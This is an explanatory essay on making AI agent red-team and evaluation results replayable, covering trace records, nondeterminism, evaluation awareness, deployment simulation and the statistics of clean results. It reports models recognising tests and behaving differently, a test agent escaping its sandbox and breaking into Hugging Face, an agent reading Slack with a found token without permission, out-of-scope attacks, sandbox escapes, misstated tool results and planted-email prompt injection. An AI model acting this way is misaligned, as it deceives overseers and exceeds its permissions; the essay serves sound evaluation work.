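A report that calls its results "replayable" should say which parts someone can replay. *BTS-AgentBench* (Kim and Lee, 2026) is unusually clear about this. Its program turns years of building sensor readings into 532 tasks for AI agents. In one task, a simulated user asks for an air-pressure reading without giving a time. The user supplies the time if the agent asks, then requests the reading nearest to 07:03 instead, and later asks which sensor the answer came from.

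Kim and Lee distinguish three replays:

- Selection replay reruns the rules that picked the tasks, using the same frozen data. It shows whether the published tasks are the ones that the stated rules would choose.
- Artifact replay starts from the chosen tasks and recomputes the correct answers from the sensor readings. It shows whether the answer key is right.
- Trajectory rescoring applies the scoring program to an agent's stored messages and tool calls. It shows whether the score follows from the trace.

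None of these involves running the model. Kim and Lee rebuilt all 532 tasks and got files byte-for-byte identical to the published ones. This is strong evidence that the test is what they say it is, but not that an agent would give the same answers if run again.

A red team could offer the same three checks. If it reports that the office assistant leaked 15 of 50 confidential files, an auditor may want to know whether the team picked the 50 by a fixed rule, whether all of them were confidential, and whether the traces support the count of 15. The auditor could not learn any of this by repeating the attacks.

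The study also shows that full traces reveal faults that final answers don't. Kim and Lee examined 216 runs that their scoring program had marked as failures. In 123 of them (57%), the final answer passed its check. Final answers alone revealed every recorded fault in just 14 runs. In the other 202, the linked records showed further faults, such as an agent querying the wrong sensor or ignoring a change that the user had asked for.

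Recorded tool calls were especially valuable. Agents checked the quality of a sensor's data 1,103 times, and the recorded tool call included the sensor's identifier every time. The identifier appeared somewhere in the conversation in 402 cases and in the final answer in only 106, or about 10%.

Two reviewers read 31 of the failed runs, and in 30 of them both found the parts of the answer they checked acceptable. Many of the 202 departures from the test's requirements may therefore be harmless to users. For an agent with access to confidential files, though, such a departure can be a finding by itself, as in *HarnessAudit*.

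### What the record has to contain

To let a model decide again, a team has to put it back in the position it was in. Solozobov lists six conditions for doing so:

| What to record | Why the office assistant's red team needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version | The supplier may have put a newer model behind the same name. |
| Everything the model had in front of it, including tool definitions and stored notes | The planted email may work only after a certain earlier message. |
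| Sampling settings, or a statement of how much the output varies | A setting that makes replies more random can change how often the attack works. |
| What any monitor saw | A monitor that reads only the assistant's replies may miss a file sent without comment. |
| The permissions and policy in force | The attack will fail if the account has since lost the right to email strangers. |
| A way to rebuild the environment and the effects of the tools | The contract, the mailbox and the address book have to be as they were. |

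The log also has to link each item to the decision in question. An archived copy of the firm's mail policy is little help if nobody can tell whether that version applied when the contract was sent. Solozobov counts evidence as missing if it can't be linked to the decision.

Solozobov turns this into a score for each property of a decision, such as what the agent did or what it had permission to do. If R_p is the set of items needed to reconstruct property p, the score is

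r_p = (number of those items in the record and linked to the decision) / (number of items in R_p)

A record of a permission decision needs four items: the action the agent requested, whether the system allowed it, which rule the system applied, and on whose authority. A log with only the request and the decision scores 2/4, or 0.5.

The overall score is the lowest r_p among the properties that a claim depends on, because an average could be high even if one of them scored 0. For example, a record that scored 1 on seven properties and 0 on permission would average 0.875, but nobody could use it to show that the assistant had permission to send the contract.

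### How complete are existing records?

Solozobov tested a simpler version of this scheme on four inputs. The simpler version gives each of 12 items 1, 0.5 or 0 points and averages them. Two public traces, one from a coding agent and one from a web research agent, each scored 0.458. A log from Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software, scored 0.667, and an example Solozobov built by hand scored 0.833. No trace met the conditions for replay.

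Four inputs are too few to show how complete records usually are, and the range from 0.458 to 0.833 overstates the quality of the evidence. The top score is for an invented example, and the Inspect log came from a run that used a stand-in for a real model. The scorer also gives credit for the purpose of the evaluation and a statement of what the evidence can't support, neither of which has to come from the trace. Without those two items, the coding agent's trace would score 0.35. The tested version also uses an average, which can hide the kind of gap that led Solozobov to prefer the lowest score.

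The two traces that scored 0.458 had different gaps. The coding trace didn't identify who or what had judged the run, and the web-research trace had an incomplete record of messages and tool calls. An auditor would need to ask the two teams for different things, so the list of gaps is more useful than the score.

The finding on replay also needs qualification, because Solozobov did not run any replays. The released program covers only part of the six conditions. It checks for an exact model version, notes on policy and counterfactual replay, and some way of finding the original run. It never gives full marks for the notes because it can't verify them, so no trace could have passed, however good its records were.

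All three inputs that Solozobov had not invented named a model, but none specified the exact version. That omission alone would prevent a faithful rerun, and a team can often fix it by saving one more line of text.

Solozobov also invented two records of the same billing conversation, both ending in success. The bare version scored 0.542. Adding the exact model version, the identity of the scorer and monitor, and the monitor's scores raised the score to 0.667. The agent behaved identically in both, so a reader who saw only "success" could not tell which record had better evidence.

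Naming the monitor isn't enough, as another invented pair of logs shows. Both logs name a monitor and record three risky actions by an agent. In one, the monitor scored all three actions, but in the other it scored only one and missed a money transfer and a deleted record. A report could truthfully say that a monitor was present in either run. Even a full set of scores would show only that the monitor had scored every action, not that the scores were correct.

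### Why the same input can give a different result

Even with a complete record, a rerun may turn out differently. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and the software usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. One different word early on can lead to a different plan and, in an agent, a different tool call.

A model can give different outputs for the same input even with random choice turned off. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A company that serves a model processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order of the sums. If two words are almost equally likely, this small difference can decide which one the model produces. Different chips or updated software can have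 the same effect.

Engineers can remove this source of variation by rewriting the model's calculations so that batch size doesn't affect the results. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which a Qwen model was asked the same question 1,000 times with random choice turned off. The model gave 80 different answers before the company rewrote the calculations and 1,000 identical answers afterward. The rewritten version was slower, and customers who use a supplier's model over the internet can't make this change themselves.

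A red team should fix the model's random choices when it investigates the cause of a failure, so that an engineer can watch the same failure as often as necessary. It should let those choices vary when it estimates how often an attack works. Nine reruns with the same random choices amount to one trial, and they are weak evidence of how often the attack would work on customers' assistants, which make fresh choices every time.

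Changes outside the model's calculations can prevent a replay. A supplier may retire the version that failed, and then nobody outside the company can run it again. A web page that contained the attack may have changed or disappeared, so the team has to save the page as the agent received it, not just the address. Hu and colleagues' system records which version of a document an agent used. In tests with changing documents, it rejected 99.5% of the out-of-date passages.

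The amount of variation also differs from model to model. Kim and Lee had each model attempt every task three times. On the main set, a GPT model got the same result all three times on at least 85 of the 86 tasks for which every attempt had a verdict. An Opus model failed at least once on 17 tasks, but it also passed at least once on at least 15 of those. Someone who reran one of the GPT model's failures would almost certainly have seen it again, but someone who reran one of Opus's would probably have seen it pass and might have concluded that the original report was wrong. These failures were ordinary mistakes rather than successful attacks, but a red team's finding can also fail to reappear on a rerun.

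A team can work out in advance how many reruns it needs to reproduce an attack. Suppose the planted email succeeds in 30% of runs, and each run starts from the same state and is independent of the others. The chance that five reruns all fail, and the engineer misses a real attack, is 0.7^5, or about 17%. With nine reruns, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7^9, or 96%. An attack that works only 5% of the time needs 59 reruns for a 95% chance.

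The original success should not count toward the attack's estimated success rate. The red team reported that run because it succeeded, perhaps after dozens of failures, so including it makes the attack look more reliable than it is. If the attack works in 3 of 10 reruns, the estimate is 3 in 10, not 4 in 11.

### A contest that counts only replayed attacks

A 2026 contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, made replay a condition for scoring. *AI Agent Security (Part 1)*, a participant's account, lists OpenAI, Google and the engineering society IEEE as hosts and a main prize pool of $240,000. Entrants wrote programs that searched for attacks on an agent with simulated files, email and web access. The simulation included 19,679 web pages and 8,746 emails, with instructions hidden among them.

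Each entry returned a list of attacks, each a series of messages to the agent. According to *Scoring*, a page of documentation for the contest's software, the evaluator resends those messages in a fresh environment, builds a new trace and scores only what happens there. The *Kaggle Red-Team Guide* adds that the evaluator ignores any traces, labels or scores that entrants supply. This deals with the kind of overclaiming that Lasso found.

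The clean start also exposes attacks that depend on leftovers from earlier attempts. While searching, a program could save the agent's state and return to it later to explore variations faster. But an attack that worked only from a saved state would score nothing unless the entry included all the messages needed to reach that state from the beginning. Red teams outside the contest face the same problem. An office assistant might leak a contract on the fortieth email because of something it saved to memory on the twelfth, and no one could reproduce the leak from a report that contains only the fortieth.

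Replay could not make up for a weak checker, however. To detect stolen data, the software looked for marker strings in what the agent sent out. The participant noticed that text containing a marker could score even if the agent had never read a real secret. Every rerun would confirm the "theft" because the same text would match again. The planted secret string that Lasso recommends is therefore a good test only if the attacker can't know it beforehand. The evaluator could generate a new string for each rerun, so that the agent would have to read it before sending it out.

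The scoring rules also affected which attacks people looked for. In *AI Agent Security (Part 2)*, the same participant reports public scores from before the contest closed. The best, 56.34 points, came from 626 very similar one-step attacks worth 0.09 points each. Stealing data several times within one attack earned no more than stealing it once, but the longer attack took more of the time allowed for reruns. The participant concluded that a contest about multi-step attacks was rewarding the shallowest ones. This is one entrant's experience and can't show what everyone did, but the arithmetic follows from the rules.

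A single rerun can also reject a real attack. An attack that works 30% of the time will fail the rerun 70% of the time, unless the organisers have made the model's outputs repeatable. That may be acceptable in a contest, which needs a quick and equal rule. It would be a poor rule for the firm, because an outsider can send the same email to every employee and needs only one assistant to follow its instructions.

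### When a bad decision replays perfectly

A log can reproduce an agent's actions exactly even when the agent should never have taken them. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system for agents that manage cloud servers. The model can act only by submitting a request, such as to shut down a server, with a reason. Separate software checks the request against company policy and the real state of the servers, carries it out if it passes, and records the decision.

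He and Yu tested the system with 7,500 ordinary requests and 2,500 unsafe ones. It blocked all the unsafe requests. They then used the log to reconstruct the 7,500 actions it had carried out, and every reconstruction matched the original.

The perfect match shows that the log preserved what the software needed to reach the same decisions again, but not that those decisions were right. The software follows fixed rules, so the same request under the same conditions should always get the same answer. If a policy wrongly allowed the office assistant to send contracts to strangers, the software would allow it again on replay, and the match would still be perfect. The test also didn't rerun the model, so it doesn't measure how often the model would make the same request.

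He and Yu say their replay guarantee also assumes that every action goes through their software and that the saved context contains everything relevant to judging whether a request is safe. An agent that found another route to the servers would leave no entry in the log. If the saved context omitted that a server held the only copy of a database, a replay would again approve shutting down that server.

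Hu and colleagues address the related problem of proving that a statement, its source and the run that produced it belong together. An agent's answer may cite a real document and come with a real log, yet the citation may have come from a different run. Their system attaches a receipt to each statement. The receipt identifies the exact words in the answer, the passage the agent relied on, the version of the document, and the steps that led to the answer.

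The receipts were tested by swapping parts between runs, statements and documents, and the system detected 1,275 of 1,280 swaps. For swapped statements, the receipts caught 99%, compared with 18% for an ordinary citation kept alongside a separate log and 23% when the citation and log shared a run number. This is good evidence that an auditor needs both the records and the links between them.

A valid receipt can accompany a false or unsupported statement. In one test by Hu and colleagues, the receipts for all 128 answers passed every check, but only 7.8% of the answers were correct. They had no reason to expect better accuracy, because they used the title of the top search result as each answer.

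Another test used 16 statements written to fool a simple check of whether a source supports a claim. The check accepts a statement if at least half of its words appear in the source, so it would accept "the contract may leave the firm" even if the source policy says "the contract may not leave the firm". It accepted all 16. In a larger test, the simple check wrongly accepted 32% of unsupported statements, while a better check that looks for contradictions wrongly accepted 7%.

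Even a perfect check that sources support the office assistant's statements would leave the assistant vulnerable to planted sources. Suppose a planted email says that the legal department has approved a new supplier, and the assistant repeats this before sending the supplier a contract. The receipt would correctly identify the email as the source, and the email would support the statement. The receipt would help an investigator trace the leak to the email, but it would not have prevented the leak.

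### Protecting the record from tampering

He and Yu's log and Hu and colleagues' receipts both use cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and even a small change to the data produces a different hash. Each entry in He and Yu's log includes the previous entry's hash. If someone edits the record of a leaked contract, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry.

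This only helps if the person who changes an entry can't also recalculate all the later fingerprints, as an administrator with full control of the log could. The firm can guard against this by regularly giving the latest fingerprint to somebody outside the administrator's control, such as an auditor. Anyone could then check the log against the auditor's copy of the fingerprint.

In He and Yu's formal description, each entry stores a fingerprint of the context in which the software made its decision. The fingerprint can confirm that a saved copy of the context is unchanged, but nobody can reconstruct the context from it. The firm has to keep the copy as well, because with only the fingerprint it could prove that some record once existed but could not replay it.

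A hash also can't show that the record was false from the start. Hu and colleagues assume that the software running the agent and recording its observations is trustworthy. An attacker who controls that software can record a harmless email in place of the malicious one and compute a valid hash for the false entry. The recorder should therefore run where the agent can't alter it, as in *HarnessAudit*, and the firm should compare the recorder's entries with an independent source such as the mail server's log.

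### The costs of keeping full traces

Replayable traces often contain the information a firm would least like to store twice. To reproduce the office assistant's decision, the red team needs everything the assistant had read, which may include customers' addresses, salary discussions and an emailed password. Hu and colleagues warn that receipts can retain sensitive text, as well as identifiers that link records about the same person. They recommend limiting access, collecting only what is necessary and deleting records after a suitable period.

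It is better to replace names before the run, because removing them afterward changes the text the model receives on replay and can spoil the result. In He and Yu's system, the model receives only made-up labels for the company's servers, and the key that links those labels to the real servers stays inside the company. A stored copy of the model's input is therefore exact but less revealing. A red team can also test on a staging copy, which leaves much less to protect.

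Full traces can also help attackers, since a record of a successful attack often shows how to repeat it. SC Media's commentary *Why human-speed defense has failed* describes an incident in which an OpenAI test agent escaped its sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agent took more than 17,000 actions, most of which led nowhere. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from the log within hours.

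Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator submitting real attack code from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. A firm that keeps full attack traces should therefore check in advance that it has a tool that can read them, preferably one that doesn't require sending stolen passwords to another company.

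These risks are good reasons not to publish everything. NIST, the US standards agency, suggests that evaluators who can't share transcripts could still publish the configurations they used and how they looked for cheating. Those details help a reader judge the method, but they aren't enough to rescore a run.

Every attack should be recorded, even though keeping only the successful ones would save space and reduce the risk, because the verdict on an attack can be wrong in either direction. Lasso's attackers overlooked 30 of their own successes, and nobody could have found them later if Lasso had deleted every run the attacker reported as a failure.

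## Does behaviour in a test match behaviour in real use?

A good trace shows what the office assistant did in a test, but the assistant may behave differently with the firm's real mail. If every employee in the staging copy joined on the same day and the supplier's address ends in "example.com", the assistant might work out that this is a test, refuse the planted email, and later obey the same email from a real supplier. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can therefore make the model look safer than it is. It can also make the model look less safe, because a model that thinks the contracts are fake may see no harm in sending one.

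### How researchers detect evaluation awareness

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can search this text for remarks about tests. They usually use another model for this and have to tell it how to treat vague remarks. *Value Leakage* (2026) grades the remarks, treating a comment that the situation feels strange as a very weak sign of awareness of being tested and a confident statement that this is a test as a strong one. Counting only strong signs will give a lower measure of awareness than counting both, even for the same model.

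Researchers can also show a model a finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. This measures whether the model can tell the difference when asked, but the model may not have made that distinction during the task.

Researchers can examine the numbers a model computes as it reads, rather than rely on what it says. They train a simple program, called a probe, to tell tests from real use by those numbers. They can then strengthen or weaken the pattern the probe found while the model is running, a technique called steering, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

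These methods can give different results. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found differences between what models represent internally, what they write, and how they respond to steering. In successive versions of Olmo, an open model, the internal signal was present before the model had learned to act as an assistant. The signal grew while the model trained on example answers and then levelled off, but steering had a larger effect after each stage of training.

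*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of clue that models use to recognise a test: exam-like formatting, memory of a published test, and context, where the model infers from the situation that somebody is checking a particular ability. As the title indicates, larger models rely more on context. Rewording a test to look less like an exam may therefore do little to fool a large model if the situation is implausible.

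### How often models recognise tests

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use by asking it to classify transcripts. It labelled 99–100% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Many of its mistakes on real conversations were understandable, because users were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

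In 26.8% of runs of the scheming tests, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test. But one test, about sabotaging safety evaluations, supplied roughly 6,000 of the 10,000 runs and had a rate of 43.7%. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, the model never wrote this, although GPT-5.2 could identify nearly all of those transcripts as tests when asked. A red team therefore can't conclude that a model mistook a test for real use just because its reasoning doesn't mention being tested.

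Newer models mention tests more often. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, recalls an earlier model that did so in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness about 13% of the time in Anthropic's 2025 tests. In results published in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo measured a rate of 41.1% for a near-final version of Astra at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Astra's rate was 50.6% at the maximum setting. Figures from different companies come from different tests, so only Apollo's comparison of the two OpenAI models is close to like for like.

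A good result can be nearly useless if the model is often aware that it is being tested. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, partly for this reason and partly because the testing was short. Anthropic withheld its full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the model often recognised the scenarios as tests, and probably did so even when it didn't say so.

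The same doubt applies to some of the best recent results. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. But suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in the output of Mythos 5.2 and the related model Fable 5.2 than in that of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

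### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. To find out whether awareness changes behaviour, researchers have to vary the model's awareness while keeping the task the same.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then steered the model's internal activity so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. The experiment is a useful positive control for steering.

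Anthropic tried something similar on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no such training. Transformer reports that suppressing internal patterns linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less and, in some cases, misbehave more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so test awareness seems to explain only part of the model's improvement. The estimate is rough because a model that is less alert to suspicious content may also be easier to trick for reasons unrelated to tests.

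Training can also make a model more aware that it is being tested. Hobbhahn says that some of the alignment training Apollo and OpenAI gave o3 at least doubled this awareness. If a model behaves better after such training, it may have learned the intended behaviour, or it may have become better at recognising tests.

Other experiments found smaller effects. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. Nayan and colleagues (2026) found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are abilities that vary independently. The effect doesn't always make models look safer. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Pan and colleagues in which models were more deceptive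 on benchmark-style prompts than in natural conversations.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute shows how hard it can be to interpret bad behaviour. The institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

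Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it correctly believed nobody could be hurt, the 60 attacks are weaker evidence about real use. But the institute notes that models from other companies have acted out of bounds in a real environment after wrongly calling parts of it simulated. A red team therefore shouldn't dismiss a failure just because the model said the environment was simulated.

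### Replaying real conversations

Instead of trying to write more convincing tests, evaluators can start from real use. OpenAI researchers described "production evaluations" in December 2025, and Williams and colleagues test a later version, which they call deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove personal identifiers, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
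2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind, then count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

If an employee asked the office assistant last month to find a contract and send it to a supplier, the firm would keep the conversation up to that request and have the new model continue from there. The request and history are real, so the model has few clues that it is in a test. On all three of OpenAI's measures of awareness, GPT-5.2's rates were similar in simulated and real conversations. For example, it classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests.

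Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour by having it continue conversations that people had begun with GPT-5.2. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
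| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts that its reasoning showed to be false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method's best result. False claims about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that increase. The last row shows its worst result, a forecast that was too low by a factor of 21 and got the direction of change wrong. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases.

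The team also compared simulation with two simpler methods. One used scores on difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For banned content whose real rate changed by at least half, simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. The other method assumed that the old rate would continue. Simulation beat it for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but simulation's average score was no better.

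Simulation was more accurate than the old rates in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed substantially. But a company can't rely on the forecasts only in those cases, because nobody knows before release which behaviours will change.

The team registered a first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release in March 2026, improved the simulation after the release, and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The final forecasts were therefore blind, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

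A match between the two rates also doesn't prove that either is correct, because the same grading model scores both sets of conversations. If it misses half of all false claims about tools, both the forecast and the rate in real use will be too low, even if they match.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue real conversations between people and GPT-5.4. The users and the model were the same, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

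This also suggests that changes in how people used the new model mattered less than one might expect. But the releases were all from the GPT-5 series. If the office assistant gains the ability to make payments, staff will send it requests that don't appear in last month's mail.

Outsiders can try a weaker version with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private data. The WildChat estimates correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, so they are informative but not a substitute for the company's own records.

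### Replaying agent sessions

Agents are harder to replay because each action depends on the result of the one before. The old trace contains results only for the old model's tool calls, and the new model may make different calls. Letting an unreleased model make those calls on live systems could cause the harm that the evaluators are trying to predict.

OpenAI has another language model simulate the tool results. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to some network services. For many commands, the simulator could run the real code and return its output.

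They then showed a judge model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The judge wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulation had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's sessions and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, meaning something a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. In one Astra session, which involved no attack, a user asked the agent to investigate duplicate notifications. The agent found a service's secret token in the settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

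The gap between 34 and 73 is too large to be due to chance, but the simulation may have affected it. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of sessions and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. OpenAI removed every task on which either model's reasoning showed this awareness and found a similar gap, with 57% fewer serious flags for Astra instead of 53%. This check is sensible, but it can't exclude tasks on which a model recognised the test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

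OpenAI gives more importance to its realism test, in which the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 42.6% of the time. But the judge was Sol, and Astra might notice things that Sol misses. The monitor also relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from Astra writing less about what it was doing. The comparison is between two simulated rates, so it lacks the check against real use that makes the chat results persuasive.

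### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, an agent works on real inputs but its actions are blocked. The firm's current assistant, or its staff, would handle the morning mail as usual, while the new assistant would read the same mail but could not send anything.

This gives a red team the baseline it needs for ordinary use. Suppose the new assistant tries to send 200 files over two weeks, and staff find that four were going to the wrong people. The firm then has a baseline error rate of 2% without exposing any contracts. It can also count how many of the 196 correct files a proposed filter would have stopped.

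Unlike replay, shadow mode uses current mail and lets the assistant search the real drive instead of a simulated one. But the software has to return a result to the assistant after it blocks an action. If it returns an error, the assistant may try another route that it wouldn't otherwise have needed. If it falsely reports success, the assistant's next steps assume an action that didn't happen, and the assistant may detect this when the file isn't in the sent folder. The firm can stop the run at the first blocked action, but then it learns nothing about later actions.

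Blocking only the obvious actions isn't enough either, because an agent with "read-only" network access can still leak data. In Red Hat's test, the contents of a file left a sandbox through name lookups. Shadow mode also can't show whether staff would catch the new assistant's mistakes or come to trust it too much, because nobody receives the assistant's drafts.

### What staged attacks add

Recorded use contains few skilled attacks. OpenAI's chat study also left out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, and conversations with attached files, which is where many planted instructions would be. Any recorded attacks were aimed at the old model. In a replay, the attacker can't read the new model's refusal and try again, so the attack becomes a fixed prompt. Shadow mode receives new attacks, but the attacker sees the reply of the system in use, not the one under test.

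Rare harms are another problem. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 1,000 emails a day, the office assistant would take more than six months to handle 200,000. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling more of the riskier conversations and then correcting the estimate for this oversampling, but this still misses dangers that no past conversation touches on.

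A red team can create rare situations and let the attacker adapt, but its results don't forecast ordinary use. In the simulated coding sessions, Astra received a serious flag in 0.063% of tasks. On a set of 1,810 prompt-injection attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. No amount of ordinary coding traffic would have produced these success rates, and they don't measure how often customers will be attacked.

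A firm can also combine the two approaches. The red team could take a recorded morning of the assistant's mail, replace the names, and add one email containing an attack. This would give the assistant fewer clues that it was being tested than an invented office would. The same mail without the added email would provide the no-attack baseline.

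## How much does a clean result or a single failure prove?

Suppose the red team sends the office assistant 520 planted emails, the assistant never suspects a test, and no contract leaves the firm. The firm can't conclude that the attack never works, because an attack that succeeds once in every thousand emails would probably fail 520 times in a row.

### What a clean result rules out

If each email independently has the same chance p of succeeding, the chance that all 520 fail is (1 − p)^520. For a success rate of 1%, that chance is 0.5%, so the firm can be fairly sure the true rate is lower. For a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 59%, so the test gives little reason to rule that rate out.

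The usual cut-off is the rate at which a clean result would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^520 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.0057

The clean result is therefore compatible with a success rate of up to 0.57%, or about one email in 174, at the one-sided 95% upper bound. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many tests, not the probability that this assistant's rate is below 0.57%. That probability also depends on what the firm knew beforehand.

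At a rate of 0.57%, someone who sent 200 such emails would still have a 68% chance of getting at least one contract. The red team would need 2,995 trials without a failure to bring the bound down to 0.1%, and almost 30,000 to bring it down to 0.01%.

### How far a result should change the firm's mind

A bound doesn't tell the firm how much more confident it should be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this by comparing two hypothetical systems, an unsafe one with harm rate p1 and an acceptable one with a lower rate p0. For n independent trials, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is

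[(1 − p1) / (1 − p0)]^n

The likelihood ratio for a clean result is the chance of getting one from the unsafe system divided by the chance of getting one from the acceptable system. A ratio of 1 means the result does not help distinguish the two, and smaller ratios favour the acceptable system. Kaur sets the acceptable system's failure rate, p0, at half the unsafe system's rate, p1, and often uses n = 520, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests.

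If an unsafe system fails 1% of the time and an acceptable one fails 0.5% of the time, the ratio of their chances of passing all 520 trials is (0.99/0.995)^520, or 0.073. A clean result is therefore about 14 times as likely from the acceptable system. A firm that initially thought the two equally likely should lower its probability that the assistant is unsafe from 50% to 7%. If the failure rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the same firm should lower its probability only from 50% to 44%.

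For exactly one failure in n trials, the ratio is

(p1/p0) × [(1 − p1) / (1 − p0)]^(n−1)

The first part is 2 here, because the unsafe system is twice as likely to fail on any given trial. The second part accounts for the 519 trials without a failure. These are the odds at several rates:

| Unsafe rate | Acceptable rate | No failures in 520 trials | One failure in 520 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for acceptable | 6.8 to 1 for acceptable |
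| 0.5% | 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for acceptable | 1.8 to 1 for acceptable |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.7 to 1 for acceptable | 1.2 to 1 for unsafe |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for acceptable | 1.5 to 1 for unsafe |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for acceptable | 1.95 to 1 for unsafe |

Kaur measures the same evidence in bits, where each bit doubles the odds. At an unsafe rate of 1%, a clean result provides 3.78 bits and a single failure provides 2.77. At 0.1%, they provide 0.375 and 0.625. A clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure only when the unsafe rate is above about 0.13%. With 100,000 trials, that threshold would be about 0.0007%.

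In the abstract, Kaur describes the clean result as "outweighing" a single failure at the higher rates. This could mislead, because in the top two rows the failure doesn't count against the assistant. A system with a 1% harm rate should fail about five times in 520 trials, so one failure is reassuring too, as Kaur explains later. The two results support opposite conclusions only when the unsafe rate is below about 0.27%.

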